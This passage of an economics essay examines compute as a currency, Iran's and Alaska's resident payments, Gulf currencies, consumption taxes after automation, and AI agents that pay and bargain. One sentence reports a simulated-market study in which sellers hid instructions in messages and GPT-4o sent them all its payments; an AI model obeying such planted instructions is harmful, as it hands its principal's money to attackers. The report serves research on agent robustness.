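Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute. Altman would presumably answer that people can sell it. Suppose a woman's monthly slice is worth 100 dollars and she wants to use only 20 dollars' worth. She sells the rest, pays a 5 percent fee, and has 76 dollars for other things. With 100 dollars in cash, she would have bought the same amount of compute and had 80 dollars left. Universal basic compute with unrestricted resale is therefore a cash payment whose size follows the price of compute, minus the cost of selling.

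People who received compute as income would still need buyers with dollars. If machines had taken most people's work, nearly all recipients would be selling their compute, and the buyers would be companies that need it in bulk. The recipients' income would then be whatever those companies paid, just as if the public owned the chips and rented them out.

Her landlord could in principle take the compute directly, and he would if he expected his plumber to take it from him. The first obstacle is that compute can't be stored. If nobody uses a chip between three and four in the morning, that hour of capacity is lost. An issuer could instead promise hours whenever the holder wants them, but those promises would have the same problem as Henry Ford's notes for electricity. A company with 1,000 chips can deliver 8.76 million chip-hours a year. If people saved a year's worth of claims and presented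 them all in December, the company could honour only about a twelfth of them that month.

Compute also isn't uniform. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found rents of about $2 to $12 an hour for the same model of chip, with one estimate of the median at $3.39. A chip that the owner can take back at any moment rents for much less than a place in an eight-chip machine at one of the biggest cloud companies. Someone who owed "one H100-hour" would therefore deliver the worst hour that met the terms. Radford's fellow prisoners had the same problem with thin cigarettes, although they could see which cigarettes were thin.

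Compute would be a poor unit of account for a lease. At 3 dollars a chip-hour, a flat that rents for 1,200 dollars a month costs 400 chip-hours. If the lease sets the rent at 400 chip-hours and the price of a chip-hour rises by 40 percent, as it has before, the tenant owes 1,680 dollars a month, although neither the flat nor her income has changed. A lease in tokens would be worse for the landlord. If the price of tokens fell 13-fold a year, he would have to charge 13 times as many tokens each year to receive the same money, an inflation rate of 1,200 percent.

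A fixed percentage of all compute capacity would hold its value best, but it is an ownership stake, like a share in a company. People save with shares but rarely buy groceries with them, because their price changes daily and grocers prefer cash. So Altman's move from compute to "compute or equities" changed less than it may seem, at least if he had a percentage in mind.

Under the state theory of money, governments could make compute more acceptable as payment by taking it for taxes. But if token prices fell 13-fold a year, tax revenue held in tokens for a year would lose 92 percent of its value, and a government that accepted chip-hours would have to use or sell them immediately.

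### Who controls the supply

Only OpenAI, or a company it allows to run GPT-7, can provide a share of the model's compute. Suppose a government promised every citizen ten million GPT-7 tokens a month. The next year, OpenAI could release a better model, move GPT-7 to slower machines, and answer citizens' requests overnight. Each citizen would still get ten million tokens, but they would be worth very little.

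An issuer can more easily deliver less than it promised if it owes people a percentage of its capacity rather than a number of chip-hours. Outsiders can test a chip, but a percentage depends on somebody counting the total. If a company owed the public 10 percent of its capacity and built its next data centre through a subsidiary, the public would need the right to 10 percent of that data centre's capacity too. Shares avoid some of these problems, because company law already gives shareholders a claim on the profits of subsidiaries and auditors already check the accounts.

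Weeks's main objection is political. People can spend cash on anything, she writes, including a campaign against the people whose taxes paid for it, and voters can replace a legislature that cuts the payment. Someone who lives on compute from OpenAI is a customer and has no such vote. This objection is strong against a company that hands out its own product, but weaker against a public body that owned the chips and sold the compute for dollars, much as Norway's wealth fund holds shares and pays for public services.

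To give everyone an equal share, the issuer must also be able to tell people apart. Altman's other venture, Worldcoin, does this by scanning people's irises, and gives them cryptocurrency for signing up. TechSpot reported in 2024 that Spain and Portugal had temporarily banned it over privacy and that Kenya had told it to stop. Telling people apart would be easier in a country with a population register than across the whole world.

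### How compute trades now

Companies that need AI chips, usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), mostly rent them by the hour or on contracts of a year or more. For a long time nobody could easily see what others paid, but several firms now publish price indexes. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and surveys into a single figure for each of three Nvidia chips, "expressed in US dollars per GPU-hour". The method has to account for sellers who start or stop publishing prices. If two sellers charge 2 dollars and a third charges 12, the plain average is 5.33. If the third stops publishing its price, the average falls to 2, although no seller has lowered its price.

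The exchanges want to base products on these indexes, and Wong and Graham's *The GPU compute index race begins* (2026) describes them pairing up with rival index providers. In August 2026 CME Group (2026) announced futures on Silicon Data's rental indexes for the H100 and its successor, the B200. "Compute has become the currency of the AI age," one of its executives said, according to The Full FX's *CME to Launch Compute Futures*. CME planned to start trading on 5 October, but Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported in September that the exchange would not have regulatory approval by then.

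CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes a planned contract that covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and settles in cash rather than compute. Suppose a start-up will need 100 chips in March and buys 100 contracts at 3 dollars an hour, which fixes its cost at 219,000 dollars. If the index settles at 4 dollars, the start-up pays 292,000 dollars for its chips and receives 73,000 from the contracts. If the index settles at 2 dollars, the start-up pays 146,000 for its chips and 73,000 on the contracts. The contracts let a company fix its costs in dollars, which it would not need to do if it already kept its accounts in compute.

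Compute futures differ from gold or oil futures because compute can't be stored, which also means it lacks a property that a store of value needs. If gold costs 4,000 dollars an ounce and a year's interest and storage cost 5 percent, gold for delivery next year can't trade far above 4,200 dollars. Otherwise traders would buy gold now, store it, and sell it forward for a sure profit. Nobody can buy March chip-hours in January and store them, so this link between present and future prices is missing, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. The price for next year could be half of today's or double it, depending on what traders expect.

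Some organisations already pay partly in compute. In August 2026 OpenAI awarded grants to 14 research projects. One of them, at the European Centre for International Political Economy, will compare ways of giving people ownership in AI and work out what a "Right to AI" could mean. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives the total as 1 million dollars in funding and up to 1 million dollars in API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models through other software. These credits are like food-bank shares, except that OpenAI counts them in dollars and sets the number of tokens each dollar buys. The credits buy more when OpenAI cuts its prices, and they protect holders from falling token prices only because they are counted in dollars. The projects also need the cash part of the grants, because their researchers have rent to pay.

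Some technology companies give their engineers a yearly budget of tokens on top of their salary. The budget works more like a company fuel card, although job offers sometimes present it as pay. An engineer with a budget of 50,000 dollars spends it on her employer's work, and she normally can't sell what is left over or use it to buy a car. She might accept a slightly lower salary in return for the tokens because they make her more productive and so more valuable to her next employer, but that reason would disappear along with wages.

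None of these prices is in compute. The indexes, futures, grants and staff budgets are all in dollars or easily converted into them, and cloud companies post their rates in dollars or other national currencies. Even the companies that own the most chips state their debts and profits in ordinary money. They have to pay for land, electricity and construction, which aren't priced in chip-hours.

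## State payments to residents in Iran, Alaska and the Gulf

Iran and Alaska pay residents money whether or not they work. Residents can spend it directly, whereas someone who received compute as income would have to sell it before paying rent. The Gulf monarchies distribute their oil wealth in other ways and tax their citizens' incomes little or not at all, so they are a natural place to test the claim that money gets its value from taxes. People in all these places still earn wages, so the cases can show how well a state payment keeps its value over the years, but not how people would live on it alone.

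### Iran's fixed payment

In December 2010 Iran's government raised the prices of bread and energy, which it had long held down, to between two and nine times their old level. In compensation, it began paying every registered resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about 45 dollars. IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* puts this at 90 dollars after adjusting for Iran's lower prices. About 70 million people received the payment in 2011, and the payments to a family of four equalled 55 percent of the minimum wage. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2017) puts the payment at 29 percent of the median household's income.

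Iranians had previously received the subsidy in proportion to the fuel they burned. If cheap petrol saved drivers 50 cents a litre, a family that used 200 litres a month gained 100 dollars and a family without a car gained nothing. The new payment was the same for both. Net of the extra they paid for energy, it was worth 44.3 percent of income to the poorest fifth of households and 3.2 percent to the richest fifth.

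Many Iranians, apparently including President Hassan Rouhani, thought the money made poor people lazy. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested this by comparing households that were paid from the start with the roughly 30 percent that registered late and missed the first three months of payments. They also compared households for which the payment was a large part of income with those for which it was small. Neither method showed a fall in work, except among young people, who had weak ties to the labour market. Service workers seem to have worked longer hours, perhaps because some used the money to expand a business.

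The first comparison covers only three months, and people who knew the money was coming might have behaved as if they already had it. According to the paper, though, poor Iranians could hardly borrow against it. Together, the two tests are good evidence that a payment of this size doesn't make many people stop working. They provide little evidence about the effect of a payment large enough to live on.

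The payment's later loss of value matters more for an economy without wages. The government kept the payment at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. Prices roughly doubled in the first three years and, by official figures, had risen more than twentyfold by 2025, when the payment bought less than a twentieth of what it had at the start. At 20 percent inflation, a fixed payment loses half its value in under four years, and at 40 percent in about two.

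Rouhani proposed ending the programme in his budget for 2018. Parliament overturned the decision, but IGC thinks the decision may have helped to set off the street protests of that winter. By then inflation had already cut the payment's value by about two thirds without any vote.

In 2022 the government introduced larger payments for most households, and later it turned to the *kalabarg*, an electronic coupon for certain foods. The coupon's credit is in rials, so inflation erodes it just as it erodes cash. Radio Farda's *غلبه گرانی بر ارزش کالابرگ* quotes a member of parliament who complained that the government had extended the coupon from 11 goods to dozens, including mineral water in some places, without raising its value. Another Radio Farda article discusses whether the coupon still protects purchasing power. In October 2026 the government was preparing to enlarge the coupon while an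 American blockade strained the economy, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

A coupon for ten kilograms of rice would keep its value to the holder, but the state would have to pay whatever the rice cost. Linking a cash payment to the price level has the same effect. When a country becomes poorer, someone has to bear the loss, and a fixed sum in a falling currency puts it on the recipients.

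### Alaska's share of returns

Alaska pays its residents a share of the earnings of the Alaska Permanent Fund. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. The legislature first planned to pay residents according to how long they had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court rejected this. The state instead paid every eligible resident 1,000 dollars in 1982.

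The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* sets out the statutory formula for the dividend. The fund's managers take 21 percent of its net income over the last five years, and the revenue department divides half of that equally among eligible residents. Suppose the fund earned 2, 8, 3, 4 and 6 billion dollars in five years, a total of 23 billion. Then 21 percent is 4.83 billion, half of that is 2.415 billion, and 630,000 people get about 3,830 dollars each. If the fund earns only 1 billion in the sixth year, the dividend falls only to about 3,670 dollars, because the formula uses the five-year total, which is still 22 billion.

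The state followed the formula until 2016, by which time oil revenue had slumped. The legislature approved an estimated 1.362 billion dollars for dividends that year, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, and Alaskans received 1,022 dollars each. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The court held that the 1976 amendment protects the money going into the fund but not the income coming out, so the legislature has to approve dividends every year and the governor can veto them.

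The formula for Alaska's dividend is still in the statute, but politicians now choose the amount. The dividend reached a record 3,284 dollars in 2022 (Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*). It was 1,702 dollars in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025, when the formula would have given about 3,800 (Bohrer (2025), *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever (KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)). It was the same number of dollars as in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much. For 2026 the state announced 1,200 dollars, including a 200-dollar energy relief payment (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)).

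Alaska's dividend competes with schools and hospitals for state money. *Alaska Stat. § 37.13.140* allows the state to draw 5 percent of the Permanent Fund's average value over five years. If that average is 76 billion dollars, the draw is 3.8 billion, and a dividend of 3,800 dollars would use nearly two thirds of it. The 1,000-dollar dividend cost 685 million dollars, and the fund pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

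The war in Iran sent the price of Alaskan oil above 100 dollars a barrel in March 2026 and gave the state a windfall. "We are absolutely swimming in money," said Will Stapp, a Republican in the state House who wanted more of it to go to residents as dividends. The House majority put most of it into schools, infrastructure and other services in a budget that passed the House by 21 votes to 19, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget*. Since 2020, dividends have been larger in election years.

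Inflation reduced the value of Iran's payment without any political decision, whereas Alaska's politicians have to cut theirs publicly in the yearly budget. Alaska's arrangement seems better for recipients, because they know who is responsible for a cut. A payment set as a share of investment returns also rises as income moves from workers to the owners of capital, which matters if AI takes over most work. But Alaska's experience shows that a formula in an ordinary law does not protect recipients for long, and in 2024 the state House rejected a constitutional guarantee.

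Alaska's fund is also too small for residents to live on. Its 83 billion dollars come to about 112,000 per resident, and withdrawing 5 percent a year would give each of them 5,600 dollars, even if the state spent none of it on services. At the same rate, paying every American 30,000 dollars a year would take a fund of 600,000 dollars per person, or 204 trillion dollars, which is more than the roughly 180 trillion that American households now own. An AI boom could make such a fund affordable, but the public would have to buy assets before their prices rose.

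### Gulf currencies without income taxes

The Gulf does not fit easily with the state theory of money. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman do not tax their citizens' wages, apart from pension contributions. Yet Saudi Arabia has kept its riyal at 3.75 to the dollar since 1986, and the other five also have stable currencies.

One explanation is that five of the six Gulf states fix their currencies to the dollar, while Kuwait uses a basket of foreign currencies. If a Saudi importer can always get a dollar for 3.75 riyals, he doesn't need to know who else will take riyals. His confidence then depends on the central bank's reserves, as the prisoners' confidence in Bully Marks depended on the shop's food.

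The reserves come from selling oil. For example, the Saudi state might sell a barrel for 100 dollars, exchange the dollars for 375 riyals at the central bank, and pay a teacher with them. When she buys a phone, the importer takes the 375 riyals to his bank to get the 100 dollars he owes the manufacturer. The riyals return to the central bank without any tax. The importer wants them because he can get dollars for them, whereas the importer in Innes's story wanted the king's tally because he owed customs duties.

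Like any promise to redeem, the peg can therefore fail if reserves run out. Oil prices collapsed after 2014, and Saudi reserves fell from more than 700 billion dollars to about 500 billion by the end of 2017 as the state went on spending. To raise revenue, Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled its rate in 2020. Bahrain and Oman followed with their own.

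Supporters of the state theory could point to these taxes and to the many other payments that Gulf residents owe in local money, such as visa fees, fines, and charges for electricity and petrol. Many Saudi employers also pay a monthly levy of several hundred riyals for each foreign worker. Knapp's test for money was whether the state's pay offices accept it. Gulf currencies meet that test through these payments as well as they would through an income tax, so the Gulf fits his version of the theory.

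The Gulf cases weaken the strong version of the claim, that money needs taxes. The Saudi riyal had been stable for more than thirty years before the sales tax. Kuwait still had neither a sales tax nor a personal income tax in 2025, yet people spent dinars without trouble. Oman plans to tax personal income from 2028, at 5 percent on anything above 42,000 rials (about 109,000 dollars) a year. The tax will affect about one resident in a hundred, so it can hardly explain why people accept the rial.

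The test is still weak, because a peg hides any effect of taxes on demand for the currency. If a sales tax made people want to hold more riyals, the exchange rate would stay at 3.75 and the central bank would gain reserves instead. At most, we can conclude that a state can keep its currency acceptable with very little tax if it owns something foreigners want to buy. In an AI economy that might be power stations or data centres, and a state without any such asset would not have this option.

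Wage labour is also widespread in the Gulf. Nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE and Qatar are foreigners, most of whom live there because they or a relative have a job. Their employers need dirhams or riyals every payday, and the workers exchange much of their pay for foreign currency to send home. Citizens get much of their share of the oil money as salaries, since most working citizens in Kuwait and Qatar have government jobs. Governments also make direct payments. In 2011 Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, about 3,600 dollars, and free basic food for more than a year. Since 2017 Saudi Arabia has paid poorer and middle-income households cash to make up for higher energy prices, much as Iran did.

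### What a state could tax without wages

Most countries have no oil fund, and paying a high income out of new money would work only while output grew very fast, as Musk's proposal showed. They would have to tax something. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. (Anton Korinek has an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.)

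Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), works out the most that a tax on labour could raise. If α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the maximum as a share of output is

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, this gives:

| Labour share (1 − α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
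|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 49% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

No government would want tax rates like these, and even the highest possible revenue, as a share of output, disappears along with the labour share. Revenue could still grow in dollars if output grew fast enough, but people would compare their payments with a much richer economy.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing what people buy. A steady consumption tax works like a tax on wages plus a single levy on existing wealth. At a rate of 37.5 percent, roughly the rate needed to replace all current US taxes, someone with 100,000 dollars saved can buy goods worth about 72,700 dollars before tax, whether she spends the money now or in ten years. The tax gives her no reason to spend sooner, whereas a yearly tax on the returns from her savings would, and would therefore slow the building of new machines.

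Without wages, a consumption tax could in theory make everyone almost equal. Take ten households, one of which owns all the machines and receives 1,000 loaves' worth of income a year. The government taxes bread and divides the revenue equally among the ten. If the owner spends all his income, a tax of 100 percent leaves him 550 loaves and gives the others 50 each. At 900 percent he gets 190 and the others get 90 each. The higher the tax, the closer all ten households come to 100 each, and the owner still has the same reason to invest.

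At a tax rate of 900 percent, however, a loaf that the baker would sell for 1 coin costs 10 in the shop, so he and the customer both gain if he sells it untaxed for 3. Neighbours would also swap things or make them at home. A very high rate would thus push some trade into barter or currencies the tax office can't see. Korinek and Lockwood count evasion and home production among the main limits on such a tax, and suggest heavier taxes on things that are easy to monitor, such as digital services.

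A moderate consumption tax would help to keep money in use, because every shop, even one with no employees, would need the state's currency to pay it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a higher consumption tax reduces income inequality if the revenue pays for a basic income, and that the result reverses if the revenue subsidises AI.

Some people would tax AI more directly. Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on the tokens that households buy but want to exempt businesses, because a tax on a factory's tokens would also raise the price of everything it makes. They mention a fee per thousand words, but with token prices falling as they are, a fixed fee would soon be too high. A fee of 10 cents on a million tokens that cost a dollar is a 10 percent tax, but after a 13-fold price fall it would exceed the price of the tokens. A tax set as a percentage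 of the price avoids this.

They would also tax rents, which are returns beyond what it takes to get someone to do something. A tax on the rental value of a beach plot does no harm to production, because the owner can't supply less beach. Andersson's land in central Stockholm also earns rent, as do radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and perhaps data that nobody can copy. Such things may be a large part of what people still pay for if machines make the rest cheap. It is difficult, though, to tell a rent from a fair reward for a risk taken earlier.

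In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own the capital and spend most of what they produce on their own growth, so people buy too little for a consumption tax to reach it. The state then has to tax the AI's capital directly and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the AI has 120 units left after its own spending, people take 4.8 and leave 115.2 to grow. If people are less willing to put off consumption in exchange for growth, the best rate in one of their examples is about 11 percent. The calculation depends on AI systems continuing to pay the tax when they own nearly everything, which seems the hardest part.

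### Cash, public funds and personal capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) leave taxes aside and ask in what form people should receive the revenue. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all work.) They rank the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces the income. Charity gives none. A universal basic income gives a little, because citizens can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. With a public fund, the state is also a shareholder and collects dividends even if a firm moves abroad. With universal basic capital, people own shares themselves and can vote them. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machines and a switch to turn them off, so that people could strike without having jobs, though they admit this sounds cartoonish.

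The case for control is that workers won votes and welfare partly because the rich needed them, and a state may stop paying people it doesn't need. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already pays large sums to the old and the disabled. That is a fair reply, but most old people once worked and have children who vote and pay taxes, while in a world without wages their children would depend on state payments too.

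Alaska's citizens collectively own a fund, but their income from it is not secure because it depends on a yearly budget fight. Owning shares personally would have protected them from that fight, but they could still have made bad decisions about the shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs for a few dollars. Trammell and Ho accept that people might save too little, and they note that some proposals would restrict sales. They also ask why the state should not pay cash instead and let people buy shares if they want them. One answer is that concentrated ownership could give a few people too much power over everyone else, including those who had sold their shares.

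As with monthly and weekly wages, the timing of these payments affects how much money people hold. The table again assumes that a household spends 36,000 dollars evenly over the year and keeps each payment in its bank account until it is spent.

| Source of income | Average balance |
|---|---|
| Cash every month | $1,500 |
| Dividends from its own shares every quarter | $4,500 |
| One yearly dividend from a public fund | $18,000 |
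| Its own shares, sold as needed at 2 dollars a sale | about $850 |

The last figure comes from a formula that the economist William Baumol published in 1952. If each sale costs b, yearly spending is Y, and shares return i a year more than money does, the cheapest average money balance is √(bY ÷ 2i). With b at 2 dollars, Y at 36,000 dollars and i at 5 percent, that is about 849 dollars. If a sale cost 2 cents, the household would hold about 85 dollars.

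If the state pays everyone a year's income on 1 October, households hold all of it that day, and by the next September shops hold it and owe it to their owners and the tax office. With a yearly income of 36,000 dollars, this requires 36,000 dollars of money per household, against 3,000 if the state pays monthly. A country that moved from monthly wages to a yearly dividend would therefore need far more money to keep prices the same. In practice the increase would be smaller, because people would put much of the dividend into bonds or shares and sell them gradually.

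In every case, uncertainty about income makes people hold more money. An Alaskan who doesn't know in spring whether her family of three will get 3,000 dollars or 11,000 has to set money aside for the heating bill. Someone who lives on her own shares needs a reserve for years when the market falls. Apart from people who can sell shares at almost no cost, those who receive a monthly payment that voters trust would need to hold the least. If they expect the payment to lose value, as Iran's did, they will save more, but not in the currency it is paid in.

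Cash payments also finance less investment in new machines than a public fund does. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model a transition in which workers' savings finance part of the investment in automation until the income from machines can finance all of it. If automation cuts wages too early, it reduces the savings that finance it. A public fund could make up the shortfall by reinvesting some of its returns, whereas a basic income would do so only if people saved it.

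## AI agents that pay one another

The payments in Iran, Alaska and the Gulf all went to people. If AI systems did nearly all the work, machines would probably make most purchases too. A system that designs bridges, for example, might buy soil data from one company and computing time from another. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks and makes purchases without step-by-step instructions.

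Agents already make small payments, and researchers have put them into simulated markets, so there is some evidence on whether machines would use money. Most of this evidence comes from agents whose designers had already given them dollars.

### How an agent pays

Web servers have long had an error code, 402 "Payment Required", that hardly anyone used. The x402 protocol, which the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, uses it to take payments. Suppose an agent requests a weather forecast that costs a tenth of a cent. The server sends back code 402 with a price and an address. The agent then repeats the request with a signed permission to move that sum in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for one dollar. A company known as a facilitator checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain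 together. The server then releases the forecast. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the facilitator, not the payer, covers the network fee. The agent needs no bank account or card, and the seller doesn't need to know who the agent is.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "Mandates" to prove that an agent had permission to buy. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop it, according to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). In the version Google launched in September 2025, a woman who asks her agent for running shoes under 100 dollars, for example, signs a mandate that records the request. When the agent finds a pair, the shop signs a cart with the exact item and price. If she is at her phone, she signs the cart too. If she is asleep, the agent can buy only within the limits she signed earlier. Her card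 company charges her as usual and can check the signatures if she disputes the bill.

### How much of the traffic is trade

Headlines about x402 usually report the number of payments, which anyone can inflate at very little cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 136.7 million payments on Base, the main blockchain for x402, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They were worth 44.1 million dollars in total, or about 32 cents each on average. The facilitators paid only about 356,000 dollars in fees for all of them, or about a quarter of a cent per payment.

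The team traced the payments and found that in 21 percent of them, wallets paid themselves or passed money round a closed loop. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets, and 15 percent reached anyone outside. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of one another in November 2025. In another group, a funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 dollars each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98 percent of the money it received back to the funder.

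At most 20.3 million dollars of the total could be real trade, and only 187,861 dollars can be shown to have reached a service in the protocol's public catalogue. That is between about 670 and 72,000 dollars a day. The range is wide because some linked wallets may belong to a company that holds money for real customers, and the ledger does not record whether they do.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) estimated how much of the trade came from agents rather than simple scripts. After Hodge removed suspicious payments, 25.6 million dollars remained across three blockchains, and between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that looked like the work of agents. The test probably misses some agents, because it classes an agent as a script if it always buys the same service at the same price. Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research firm, is more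 optimistic and cites data showing that the artificial share of payments has fallen from around 90 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. Even if that is right, agents spend very little, roughly 5,000 to 11,000 dollars a month in 2026 by Hodge's estimate.

### Agents that shop and haggle

Simulations and office trials show more about how agents behave as buyers and sellers. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers bought meals and home repairs from agents for 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as tacos and free parking, and the researchers scored each purchase by the items' value to the customer minus the price.

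Microsoft's summary of the *Magentic Marketplace* results reports that the best models came close to the highest possible score when the search tool showed them only the three best matches. Raising the limit on search results from 3 to 100 lowered GPT-5's score from about 2,000 to 1,400 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 1,800 to 600. Almost all the models took the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. When some sellers hid instructions in their messages, GPT-4o sent them all its payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt.

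Newer models have replaced all of these, so the particular mistakes may be gone. But the habit of accepting the first offer matters for money, because prices are informative only if buyers compare them. A seller who knows the buyer will take the first offer has no reason to lower the price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees in an Anthropic office. Each employee got 100 dollars, and an agent interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained with one another for a week without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, which is not far below the low end of Hodge's monthly figure for agents on x402. One agent looking for a bicycle offered up to 100 dollars and suggested adding Halloween decorations and paintings, but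 settled for 65 dollars.

In parallel runs, some employees' agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and others used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. The employees did not notice the difference, and rated deals by either model as equally fair. If gaps like this held for everything people buy, someone with the weaker agent would get about a tenth less for her money than someone with the same basic income and the stronger agent.

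### Which money the models choose

The designers chose the money in all these trials. In March 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Study* (2026) asked 36 models to choose for themselves. Each model answered 28 questions about saving, paying, pricing and settling debts nine times, which gave 9,072 answers. The institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* reports that the models chose Bitcoin in 48 percent of answers, stablecoins in 33 percent and ordinary currency or bank money in 9 percent. They chose Bitcoin in 79 percent of the answers about saving and stablecoins in 53 percent of those about paying.

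The institute works on Bitcoin policy, so it has an interest in its conclusion that agents will demand Bitcoin infrastructure. Its founder used to run policy at a Bitcoin company, and another of the researchers led a US senator's work on Bitcoin. The institute told the models to judge money by its "censorship resistance" and "counterparty risk", among other things, and asked in one question for savings that did not depend on any single country's monetary policy, which are the usual arguments for Bitcoin. It also counted stablecoins as a rejection of traditional money, although most of them are promises to pay dollars. Stablecoins and traditional money together made up 58 percent of the answers about paying, and 45 percent of those about pricing, against 47 percent for Bitcoin.

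In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wenbin Wu (2026) of the University of Cambridge tested how much the wording of the question mattered by having nine models rank eight assets. Bitcoin came fifth on average as "reliable money" and sixth as a reserve asset. When the question was about an autonomous economic agent, as in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's test, its average rank rose to 1.2. It is hard to call this a preference, and the institute concedes in its *Methodology* that models' answers reflect training data and do not predict what agents will use.

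Agents pay in whatever currency sellers accept. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the value on the x402 network moved in USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar.

### Whether a common money emerges

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas gave each AI agent one good and made it want another. A few agents could barter successfully, but with eight to twelve of them, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. The researchers then let the agents issue IOUs, but these did not start to circulate as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why this would be sensible. This result differs from Menger's view that traders would arrive at money without anyone planning it. When the researchers set up an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted.

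The planner's failure is weak evidence that agents need money. The exchange could satisfy everybody, so a simple program could have handed out the goods directly, using a list of who had what and who wanted it. The IOU result is more interesting because the only obstacle was the agents' own behaviour.

Much simpler programs have done better. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) reviews simulations going back to 1990, in which programs that learn from experience came to use one of the goods as money. *Origin of Money* describes a similar model in which one or two goods become money, depending on what the agents believe at the start, and can lose that role if a few agents change strategy. These programs adjust over many trades, which is closer to Menger's account, in which traders copy what works. Language models that know the theory but meet only briefly may not settle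 on a shared money.

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) came closer to testing fiat money. Zhang and Shang put six agents in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent had a balance of "energy", lost 3 units a day, and shut down at zero. Agents earned 14, 22 or 34 units for solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but there were only three puzzles a day. Across the twelve main worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy, many of them to agents about to run out. In four other worlds, agents could still see and send energy but didn't need it to keep running. They made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where they did need it.

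Once the unit was useless, the agents stopped treating it as money. They still had things to trade, and they made 36 promises of access to puzzles and exchanged votes for access five times. But six agents can probably remember who promised what, as members of a small kibbutz can, so they may not have needed money.

AI agents may not spend the money they receive. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents earn wages and run businesses in a simulated district of Pokhara, a tourist city in Nepal, for up to 26 weeks. They gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, and 311 time steps later those agents still held 96.7 percent of the money. The velocity of the new money (V in MV = PY) was therefore close to zero. A person who needed food would have spent it. The result may depend on the language model, since switching models changed every outcome the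 team measured.

### One owner or several

Machines with the same owner can often work together without paying each other. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius, which at first lost money. Anthropic then gave it a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and had to approve financial decisions. The arrangement resembles a kibbutz in that customers paid the shop in dollars but the two agents did not pay each other. Discounts fell by about 80 percent under the manager, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic doubts that it helped much.

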